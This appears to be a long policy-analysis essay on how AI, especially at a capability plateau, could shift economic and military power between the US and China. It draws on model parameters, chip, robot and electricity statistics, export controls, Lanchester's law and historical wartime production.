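In a summary article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that 82 of the 4,000 runs reached economic dominance by accumulation alone. For a plateau, though, the 82 should be compared with only the runs that had no self-reinforcing technology. We estimate that there were roughly 1,500 of these, because Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, and three-eighths of that range is below zero. About 5% of these runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78% of the rest.

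Within the sampled ranges, a positive λx practically always makes the gap grow, so the 844 runs in which it tended to close must be among the 1,500 without self-reinforcement. More than half of those 1,500 runs therefore converged, and nearly 40% diverged too slowly to reach a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

These percentages are shares of sampled assumptions, not probabilities. If the range for λx had ended at 0.10 instead of 0.50, only a quarter of all runs would have had self-reinforcing technology, and far fewer would have reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma based the upper end on estimates of how much automated research could speed up AI progress. There was no evidence for setting the ranges of β and ρ, so they run from zero to one.

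Where a hundredfold gap did appear without self-reinforcement, it took a median of about 14.5 years, compared with about 10 with self-reinforcement. This leaves a follower more time to intervene.

### What a plateau does to the parameters

The technology in Sytsma's model includes everything that makes labour more productive, such as robots and factories as well as AI. A plateau in AI ability therefore changes some of the model's parameters much more than others.

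| Parameter | Sampled range | Likely effect of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| λx, whether a technology gap closes or feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Negative for AI, and probably for other technology that rivals can copy |
| β, learning from use | 0 to 1 | Near zero for AI, but still positive for robots and factories |
| ρ, better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 | Low, because both sides have equally good AI |
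| λz, closing of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | More strongly negative between industrial rivals |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | High, because chips and robots limit how much AI labour a bloc can use |
| μ, income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | No direct effect, though an arms race could raise it |
| λh, closing of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.1 | Depends on trade and construction more than on AI |

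The model also has a parameter η, sampled from 1 to 16, for the productivity of an AI worker compared with a person. At a plateau, η would probably be in the lower part of that range, because an AI worker would outproduce a person mainly by working longer hours. But η would not create a gap, since it would be about the same on both sides.

Estimates of how much a country can learn from running more robots and factories differ widely. The flywheel parameters imply that if one bloc permanently used twice as much AI labour as the other, its technology would end up about 23 times as good. Ordinary manufacturing experience suggests a much smaller gain. If costs halve every time production has doubled three times, as they have across the whole economy, a country that has produced twice as much should be only about 1.26 times as productive.

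To match that figure, β would have to be about a third of the rate at which the technology gap closes, which lowers it from 0.9 to 0.067 if the other flywheel parameters are unchanged. When hardware is scarce, the left side of the inequality is 0.0067 and the right side is still 0.02, so the gap closes. Even with μ at 0.1, the top of its range, the gap would grow only if the hardware gap closed at less than about 13% a year.

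The outcome at a plateau therefore depends heavily on λh. Sytsma derives its range from construction times, which are 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. At these values, a hardware lead would halve every two to seven years if the leader's higher income did not renew it. This is a strong assumption, because the leader can finish another chip plant in the five years a follower might take to build one.

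In Sytsma's equation, the ratio between two equally matched automated economies stays fixed only if μ equals the rate at which the hardware gap closes. The sampled ranges meet that condition only at their edge, where μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.1. The right side of the inequality is then zero, so the ratio stays fixed if there is no learning from use, and any such learning makes the gap grow.

So the simulations probably understate how long hardware leads would last in an automated economy, just as they overstate how long technology leads would last in a plateau. Correcting both errors would produce fewer runs with a hundredfold gap, fewer in which the follower caught up, and more in which a moderate lead lasted for many years.

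### What trade could still do

If copying only equalises growth rates, the follower needs another way to close the gap in factories and robots. It could reinvest more than the leader or buy machines. Buying machines would help most early on, when machine tools and other capital goods are scarce. A leader that guarded its designs but sold its rivals robots and machine tools could lose several years of its head start. Refusing to sell the machines might protect its lead better than keeping the designs secret.

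Sytsma's model can't show this effect directly, because it has no trade in goods and a fixed saving rate. It also assumes that catching up doesn't become proportionally easier as the gap widens. If catching up did become easier in this way, Sytsma notes, fewer runs would diverge, and the runaway gaps would level off at a very large but finite size.

The main model also makes the simplifying assumption that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. Sytsma also works through a version in which AI can't fully replace people. In that version, a lead in AI produces a smaller lead in income while people still do much of the work, but a decisive economic advantage remains possible. Countries with large skilled workforces would therefore probably keep up better in the early years of automation than the main model implies.

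The restriction to two blocs is more serious, because it leaves out alliances and neutral countries. Several followers could pool their factories and research, and a country outside both blocs could sell to either. At a plateau, that country would have AI as good as the leader's, so it could make robots and machine tools for the follower without the leader's help. To keep its rivals short of machines, the leader would have to persuade or force other industrial countries to stop selling to them, and would also have to prevent its own customers from reselling its machines.

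## Who holds the chips, factories and power today, and what does each buy?

A leader can keep its rivals short of machines only if it makes most of them or has leverage over whoever does. No country is in that position today. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but China has more factories, installs far more robots and generates about twice as much electricity.

### How many workers a chip can run

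If every country's AI is equally good, a country's chips determine how many AI workers it can run. Binder's estimate starts from a modern server with eight chips, which performs about 30 PFLOP/s (30 million billion calculations a second). The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 1 PFLOP/s is plausibly enough to match a human brain, so the server could run 30 minds at human speed. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so each mind could do the work of about 4.4 employees, and the server the work of about 130.

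Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. An H100 performs about 2 PFLOP/s, enough for nearly nine workers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for 150 million workers, slightly fewer than the number of people employed in the United States.

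Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and the number of workers changes in proportion:

| Computing needed to match one brain | Workers per H100-equivalent | Workers on 17.1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 880 | 15 billion |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 9 | 150 million |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 0.09 | 1.5 million |

A lead in chips is worth most somewhere between the first and last rows. In the first row, today's chips could already do the work of more people than are alive, so a country would gain little from having several times as many chips as its rival. In the last row, all the chips in the world would replace the workforce of one large city, which is too little for anyone to automate an economy.

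Calculations per second are a crude measure of what chips can do, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Why extra workers add less and less

The United States has roughly seven times as many chips as China, which could let it run seven times as many AI workers. They would not do seven times as much research, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Copies of one AI model may be especially prone to this, since they tend to have the same ideas. Growth economists often assume that the speed of research rises with the number of researchers raised to some power below one. Nobody knows the right power for AI researchers. If it is one half, seven times as many researchers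 make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, and if it is three-quarters, 4.3 times as fast.

An owner of spare chips can avoid some duplication by running fewer, faster workers, because a fast worker can build on its own earlier results. But any chip can run a single worker only so fast.

Experiments also limit how much extra thinking power can speed up development. Suppose that half the time spent developing a battery goes on thinking and half on waiting for test cells to charge, discharge and age. Seven times the thinking power would make the project only 1.75 times as fast, and unlimited thinking power would only double its speed. More test equipment would help, but somebody has to manufacture it. Equipment also limits production. Once every machine tool in a country has an operator on every shift, another million AI machinists would have no machines to operate.

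### The American lead in chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. If those shares apply to the Stanford total, then by Carlsmith's central estimate the United States could run about 108 million AI workers and China about 15 million.

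In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. That count covered clusters of chips, while the newer one uses customs and production data, so China's share may not really have fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes Europe has roughly 5%.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their chips are in other countries, whose governments could seize them or cut off their electricity in a crisis.

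The gap in production is wider than the gap in chips already installed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000. On that forecast, Nvidia alone will make more computing power this year than the world total in the Stanford report.

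Nvidia's lead is about four to one in chips and 26 to one in calculations. In an interview with the newsletter Faster, Please!, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also said that the size of the lead depends on what is counted. He puts the current American lead in production at about 20 to one and thinks it could shrink to eight to one by 2028. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2028 is about 100 to one.

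These forecasts measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Fedasiuk's figure for 2028 compares the number of chipsets each country makes. Epoch AI compares computing power, covers only Huawei, and assumes that Huawei must use Chinese-made memory. China could well narrow the gap in the number of chips while falling further behind in performance per chip.

A lead in chips also needs constant renewal. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the last twelve months of sales account for about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country that could get no more chips would lose 60% of its share of the world total in one year and 84% in two. A lead in steelworks or power stations lasts much longer, because the world's stock of them grows by only a few per cent a year.

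The American lead also depends on other countries. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States has organised a supply-chain partnership, Pax Silica. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, its members include Japan, which makes chip-making equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. Nvidia's supply chain also relies on critical minerals from China, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as the United States.

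### Why Huawei can't simply make more

Huawei's immediate problem is memory. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks before American export controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei makes this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the 1.5 million will use slower, ordinary memory.

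The processors themselves are easier to get. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all its capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of AI processors a year.

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese memory:

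| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable memory | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined lead | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

In this forecast, China makes rapid progress in memory, but Huawei loses most of the benefit because Nvidia's processors improve faster. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC can. Under very optimistic assumptions, China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

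If AI stops improving, the main use of chips will be to run finished models, and this often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei does somewhat better by that measure. If its newest chip sells for about $20,000, it may match Nvidia's on memory speed per dollar, though it performs less than a third as many calculations per dollar. A Chinese AI worker might therefore cost little more than an American one, but there would be far fewer of them. (Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap in cost larger than this.)

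### Chips that China smuggles, rents and turns away

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the AI computing power in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

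Epoch AI estimated both how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many appeared on the Chinese black market. The two distributions overlap substantially, which is some reassurance. Trade records offer a partial check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At Binder's price of $275,000 for an eight-chip server, the difference would buy about 93,000 chips. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right, about four-fifths of them took other routes or went unrecorded.

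American policy has also changed direction several times. The United States tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China, and official exports paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

In early 2026 a new American rule allowed sales of the much faster H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could make until at least 2028 or 2029. But China has been reluctant to take them. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports, according to reports cited by TIME. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for large-scale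 import. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so that stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

China's shortage is therefore partly a choice. Gavekal's *Chips* suggests that Beijing will accept some drawbacks if tighter controls push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. More customers would expose more of the faults in Huawei's chips and give Huawei a reason to fix them. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on those chips, it couldn't complete the training, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

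Chinese companies could also rent remote access to chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that no caps applied to this access, even for chips more advanced than the H200, and that cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

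If that is right, and smuggled chips make up a third of the chips physically in China, rented chips add as much as another third to that total. The American lead in usable computing power would then be a little over five to one instead of seven to one.

A new American rule aims to close this gap in the controls. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced AI chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Based on the figures above, full enforcement would remove about a quarter of the computing power Chinese companies use. Gavekal expects a sharp squeeze but says the rule's effect will depend on enforcement.

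It is too early to measure the rule's effect, but the evidence is fairly consistent that older controls have worked much better on lithography machines and memory, which China needs to make its own chips, than on finished chips, which are easy to hide and even easier to rent. Controls on finished chips can still limit how many AI workers China can run this year. Only the controls on equipment and memory are likely to matter over the four to eight years that an automated economy might take to double for the first time.

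### Factories, robots and electricity

China leads by almost every measure of physical industry. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade association, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024 (*World Robotics 2025*). China installed 295,000 of them, more than half, and the United States installed 34,000.

Chinese companies also made most of the humanoid robots built in 2025, and they dominate the market for small drones. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the world market, sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics. The cheapest cost about $1,600. Chinese robot makers often work in the same industrial districts as their suppliers and customers, so they can improve designs faster than firms with suppliers in several countries.

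China's lead in manufacturing as a whole is smaller. It accounts for between a quarter and a third of the world's manufacturing value added (the value of factory output minus the cost of materials and parts), depending on the prices used. The United States accounts for about a sixth. Market prices probably understate China's lead in physical output, since many goods are cheaper there.

Additions to electricity supply are hard to compare because official figures for new power stations give their maximum output. In 2024 China connected about 277 gigawatts of solar panels and 80 gigawatts of wind turbines, while the United States added just under 50 gigawatts of all kinds. On average, Chinese solar panels produce only about an eighth of their maximum output, and wind turbines about a quarter. The new Chinese panels and turbines would therefore supply about 55 gigawatts on average, which is still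 more than the maximum output of everything the United States added.

Electricity will not limit China's AI workforce in the next few years. All the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 9 gigawatts, at Binder's figure of 12 kilowatts per eight-chip server. The wind and solar power China adds in one year could run about six times that many chips, leaving aside the batteries needed at night.

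The United States has the opposite problem. Its present chips need only a small share of its electricity, but companies still struggle to connect new data centres to the grid. Fedasiuk adds that many Americans don't want data centres near them. Fedasiuk would like American companies to build more of them in friendly countries with spare energy, which would get the chips running sooner but put more of them under foreign jurisdiction.

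| | United States | China | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | US, 7 to 1 |
| AI computing power made in 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | US, 26 to 1 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 | China, 9 to 1 |
| Electricity generated | about half of China's | about twice America's | China, 2 to 1 |
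| Manufacturing value added | about a sixth of world total | a quarter to a third | China, up to 2 to 1 |

The United States and its allies in the European Union, Japan and South Korea together produce more manufacturing value added than China. But China generates more electricity than the United States, the European Union and Japan combined, and it installs more than twice as many industrial robots as the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together.

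### Which lead would matter more at a plateau

The US Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, like the one that carried industrial countries far ahead of the rest in the nineteenth century. It cites Robin Hanson's result that growth would rise to at least 45% a year if AI could do every human task. At that rate, a country's economy would grow fivefold in five years relative to a rival's growing at 5%. But the council leaves such AI out of its analysis and concentrates on investment, adoption and the performance of AI models. If AI capabilities plateaued, model performance would no longer separate the leading countries.

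Fedasiuk's report for the American Enterprise Institute, *Voltcraft: Industrial Competition in the Age of AI*, treats AI as a contest between industrial systems and focuses on who can make computing power and install it around the world. Fedasiuk fears that China will use subsidies to undercut everyone else on chips, as it did on solar panels, and expects it to make advanced chips in volume within five or six years. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that American debate focuses too narrowly on chips, leading models and cloud services.

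Converting the leads in chips and electricity into time makes them easier to compare. The American lead in chips is seven to one, or 2.8 doublings. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so the United States is about two years ahead. China's lead in electricity is only one doubling, but electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand. If the first doubling of an automated economy takes four to eight years, the United States would need that long to reach China's current electricity output.

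This comparison overstates China's position, because export controls prevent it from expanding its chip production at the world's pace. A more useful test is whether China has enough chips to begin. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of its total, China had about two million at the end of 2025. At Carlsmith's central estimate, they could run four million robots around the clock, about as many humanoids as the whole world might have after four years of rapid expansion. China could run the robots in its first automated factories with the chips it already has, although it would have few left for office work or research. In the optimistic forecast for 2030, Huawei's output for a single year could run another 24 to 36 million robots.

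If matching a brain took a hundred times more computing, the same two million H100-equivalents would run only 40,000 robots. China's factories would then still depend on human workers until the country could make or buy far more chips, and the American lead in chips would be the one that mattered. The value of each side's lead therefore depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match a brain, which nobody has measured.

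Even at the central estimate, the United States could use its surplus AI workers to look for better manufacturing methods. If they found methods that let American factories double every six months while Chinese factories doubled every year, the United States would make up a twofold deficit in one year. The advantage would last only until China copied the methods. With seven times as many AI researchers, the United States might keep finding new ones, but probably at much less than seven times China's rate, for the reasons above.

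An authoritarian state that lost the race to human-level AI might still win the industrial race, where Davidson and MacAskill suggest it could have a structural advantage. Such a state can hold down consumption and overrule local opposition to factories and power lines. China already invests about two-fifths of its output, roughly twice the American share. Its leaders also seem mainly interested in putting AI to work. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that reaching human-level AI as such is not their goal.

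If AI plateaus at human level, reaching that level second would be only a small disadvantage, provided the delay were short. Suppose China got there two years after the United States. If American electricity output takes five or six years to double for the first time, and grows slowly at first, it would have risen by less than a third in those two years. China would still generate over one and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and could start its own build-out with more factories and shorter construction times. A delay of five or six years would be much more serious, because by then the United States would have roughly caught up in electricity and built a mature robot industry.

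The suggestion is weaker if the American bloc holds together. Japan and Germany make many of the world's best machine tools, and machine tools are among the scarcest goods early in a build-out. If those countries sold them only to each other and to the United States, China would have to rely on its own, which are plentiful but often less precise. If they sold to both sides, China could put the tools to work sooner because it has more electricity and builds faster.

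## How does a larger economy become a military advantage?

Economies of the same size can produce very different amounts of arms. The United States and the European Union together have about twenty times Russia's output. But in early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about three million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe together made about 1.2 million. Russia had kept more of its old shell plants and had switched to war production sooner. The richer side could build more plants, but they might not open before a war ends.

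### From factories to forces

An automated economy would be unusually well suited to making weapons, because a much larger share of its output would be machinery. Machinery output could be about thirty times as large by the time total output had doubled. Robots that assemble excavators could assemble armoured vehicles after some retooling, and Binder points out that the state could build its arsenal without defence workers.

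Making weapons slows growth because it uses output that could have built more factories. If an economy that could grow at a rate of 0.59 a year by reinvesting everything instead spends a tenth of its output on arms, its growth rate falls to about 0.53, and after ten years it is 45% smaller than it would have been. The turnpike theorem implies that a leader would do best to build factories first and arms later, which would leave it rich but lightly armed for several years.

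Arsenals also grow more slowly than output because armies keep weapons for decades. Suppose two countries each have 20 years' worth of arms production in service and retire one year's worth annually. The first country's output doubles in five and a half years and doubles again by year eight, while the second's stays flat. Both keep spending the same share of output on arms. By year eight the first country makes four times as many weapons a year as the second, but its arsenal is only about a third larger.

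The gap could then widen quickly. If the leader raised arms spending from 3% of output to 30%, it would make 40 times as many weapons a year as it did at the start and double its arsenal in about eight months. The United States spent about 40% of its output on the military at the height of the Second World War, so 30% is possible.

Factories need time to make that switch. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but didn't reach one aircraft an hour until 1944. The plant made the B-24, a four-engined bomber that became the most-produced American military aircraft of the war despite its complexity (Benitez, 2026, *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet*). New designs take longer. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

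Weapons also need crews and supplies. Germany built more than three times as many aircraft in 1944 as in 1941, but by then it was running out of fuel and experienced pilots, so many of the new aircraft achieved little. AI would remove most of the training delay, because once one AI pilot can fly an aircraft, the air force can copy it into all the others. Transport would remain slow, because robots might load ships faster but the ships would still have to cross the ocean. The United States needed almost six months to bring half a million troops and their equipment to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991.

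Armed forces can also be slow to change how they fight. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary interviewed for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), thought that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to serving a feast to someone who can't open their jaw. A robot army might adapt faster than a human one, since a software update can change how every robot fights, but its commanders would have to trust the update first.

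### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how numbers affect a battle. Two forces of sizes A and B shoot at each other, and every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each unit of the first force destroys a enemy units per hour, and each unit of the second destroys b. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

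dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

If the units on both sides are of equal quality, a force of 2 that fights a force of 1 to the end destroys it and has √(4 − 1), or about 1.73, left, a loss of only 13%. Numbers matter this much because a larger force both destroys the enemy faster and can absorb more losses.

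| Numerical advantage | Share of the larger force lost | Quality advantage the smaller force needs for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 25% | 2.25-fold |
| 2 to 1 | 13% | 4-fold |
| 3 to 1 | 6% | 9-fold |
| 4 to 1 | 3% | 16-fold |
| 10 to 1 | 0.5% | 100-fold |

If output doubled every year and the leader turned a two-year head start into a force four times as large, the rival would need weapons 16 times as effective to match it. When both sides have equally good AI, it is hard to see how the rival could gain such a large advantage in quality.

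The law fails when units can't all fight at once. In a narrow pass, extra troops wait behind the front. If a force of 2 attacks an enemy of 1 but arrives as two separate groups of 1, the first group and the enemy destroy each other, and only the second group survives.

The square law also fails when both sides fire into an area without seeing their targets, because a larger force then gives the enemy more to hit. Strength is then quality multiplied by numbers, rather than by numbers squared, so a threefold advantage in numbers offsets only a threefold advantage in quality.

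The model also leaves out retreat, fortifications, reinforcements and nuclear retaliation. Analysts who fitted Lanchester's equations to daily losses at Kursk in 1943 and in the Ardennes in 1944 have generally not found the square law to be the best fit. The last column of the table is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Swarms of networked drones might fit the law's assumptions better than infantry did, because many drones can attack any target that one of them sees. Jamming the network would remove much of that advantage.

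### What past wars suggest

The Second World War is the best-known example of a larger economy becoming a military advantage. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allies had about twice the Axis powers' output in 1942 and three times as much in 1944. That year the United States alone built about 96,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan together built fewer than 70,000.

The Allies' larger economies gave them better equipment in several fields, as well as more of it. They were ahead in code-breaking and several kinds of radar, and only they built an atomic bomb, so the war was not a clean test of quantity against quality. *The Myth of Allied Technological Inferiority*, a pseudonymous historical essay by Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), disputes the popular story that superior German weapons lost to sheer Allied mass. It also disputes the recent analogy that casts the United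 States as the new Germany and China as the new America.

Scale also took years to have its effect. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although France and Britain together had a larger economy and more tanks.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that a country's power depends on its net resources, meaning what is left after it feeds, governs and protects its population, rather than its total output. A country with a large, poor population uses most of its output on these needs. As a rough proxy for net resources, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per person, and found that this identified the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP alone. China, for example, had a larger economy than Britain in the mid-nineteenth century but lost both Opium Wars.

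The idea of net resources applies well to an automated economy, because robots, unlike workers, don't need food. After people consume their share and worn-out machines are replaced, the remaining output is available for growth or war. Beckley's proxy applies less well, since output would no longer depend on the number of people.

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) makes the main case against judging military power by resources. Biddle found that the usual measures of material strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars only slightly better than a coin toss. He argues that how troops fight matters more, and that successful armies use cover, spread out, and combine different weapons so that some units pin the enemy down while others move. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for instance, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans facing them in Normandy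 but failed to break through.

Beckley and Biddle disagree less than their results suggest, because skill partly depends on wealth. Rich countries can afford to educate their soldiers and train them for years. Human-level AI should also narrow differences in skill, since any army could get tactical advice as good as its rival's, and any robot could learn to use cover. If skill allowed smaller forces to win in the past, equally good AI on both sides would make numbers more decisive.

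Vietnam and Afghanistan are also evidence against predicting the winner of a war from total economic output. The United States had more than a hundred times North Vietnam's output and rarely lost a large battle, but it could not defeat its opponents without more casualties and spending than the American public would accept. The Taliban survived twenty years of war with American forces and took Kabul in 2021. In both wars the weaker side had support or refuge across a border, and the United States used only a small part of its resources. These cases are weak evidence about a war between industrial states, but they show that destroying an army is easier than controlling a population.

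The most recent evidence on mass production comes from Ukraine, which built about two million drones in 2024, most of them small and many costing a few hundred dollars. By early 2025, drones were causing most losses at the front, by common estimates. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely because of jamming.

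Yousef (2026) argues in *The New Economics of Warfare* that cheap, autonomous weapons are eroding advantages once held almost exclusively by major powers. The war in Ukraine partly supports this. Russia's economy was about ten times the size of Ukraine's, but after three years of full-scale war Russia held only about a fifth of the country. Drones helped Ukraine by inflicting extremely heavy losses on attacking forces.

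But Ukraine could keep fighting only with help from countries far richer than Russia, and Russia soon made huge numbers of drones itself. A country with four times the factories can make four times as many cheap drones, so their low price doesn't cancel an advantage in scale. Cheap drones do make conquest harder, because even a much smaller economy can produce them by the million.

### Weapons from a broad industrial base

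A larger economy can also give an army better weapons. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe examine how general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer affect military power. These technologies keep improving, spread to a far wider range of uses than submarines or aircraft engines do, and reach their full value only after other technologies have adapted to them.

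Electricity changed communications, transport, fortifications and the control of weapons. It also made factories more productive, so they could make more arms. These changes took decades. Engineers had the dynamo by 1866 and the transformer by 1886, but electrical equipment was still spreading through the armed forces in the early twentieth century.

Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies can preserve or widen military gaps between countries. An army relies on civilian engineers, factories and power networks for every innovation that uses electricity, so a country with a strong electrical industry gains from all these innovations. Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow the gaps, because private companies develop them and lagging countries can adopt them cheaply.

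Their main example is Russia, which pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but had too weak an electrical industry to use electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia still kept up with Britain in submarines.

One technology in a few countries is weak evidence, and Russia was behind Britain in much besides electricity. The comparison with submarines helps because it shows that Russia's general poverty did not hold it back equally in everything.

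Ding later made a similar argument about whole economies in a book discussed at GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024). He emphasizes how well a state spreads a new technology through its economy, regardless of who invented it. This matters even more at a plateau in AI capability, where the advantage would go to whichever country used AI in the most factories, supply depots and headquarters.

It is not clear whether the United States or China has the stronger industrial base, since the United States leads in chips and China leads in robots and electricity. The economy took decades to adjust to electricity. AI workers could probably make the adjustment to AI faster, because they could do much of the redesign themselves. But if it still took ten years, a two-year head start would give the leader only a modest advantage for much of that time.

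### Does twice the GDP mean a 30-year lead?

In January 2026, on Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure probably comes from a historical average. Davidson's essay for Forethought notes that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. By that reasoning, a country with twice its rival's output is where the rival would be in 30 years.

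Doubling the size of an economy does not, as a general rule, put a country's weapons 30 years ahead. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, which is three doublings, but American weapons are not 90 years ahead of British weapons. Most of the difference in size comes from population, and the two countries share most of their technology. A country that doubled its economy by building exact copies of its factories would gain no technological lead.

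A better argument is that a larger economy can pay for more research. Suppose a country's level of technology depends on all the research it has ever done. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4% a year. At that rate, total past research doubles every 17 years. A country that had done twice as much research as its rival, and kept the results secret, would be about 17 years ahead.

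Doubling the research budget wouldn't produce that lead immediately. If research has grown 4% a year, all past research adds up to about 25 years' work at the current rate. If one country doubled its research for a decade while its rival continued as before, it would have 45 years' worth and its rival 35, which is a lead of only about six years at that growth rate.

AI researchers could make the lead grow much faster. If the rival did 100 times as much research as before and the leader 200 times as much, ten years of AI research would far exceed all earlier human research. The leader would then have almost twice its rival's total, which would put it nearly 17 years ahead. For a 30-year lead, it would need to do about 3.3 times as much research as its rival.

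By the same formula, a sevenfold advantage in AI researchers, which is about the size of the American advantage in chips, would eventually produce a technological lead of almost 50 years. But the need for experiments would reduce that lead, and *The Industrial Explosion* notes that some kinds of technological progress might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun. The calculation also assumes that rivals learn nothing from each other, so leaks would shrink the lead further.

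Even if AI plateaued, a lead in scale could still become a lead in technology, though probably a smaller one than 30 years for each doubling. If progress were ten times faster than today, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects from AI researchers, a lead equal to 17 years of progress at today's pace would last less than two years. The leader would have only that long to put each new weapon into service before its rival could match it.

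Current procurement is far too slow to keep up with AI-accelerated research. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American submarines was first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retired. An automated economy that could replace its whole arsenal in a year or two would gain much more from such discoveries than a rival that kept its weapons for decades.

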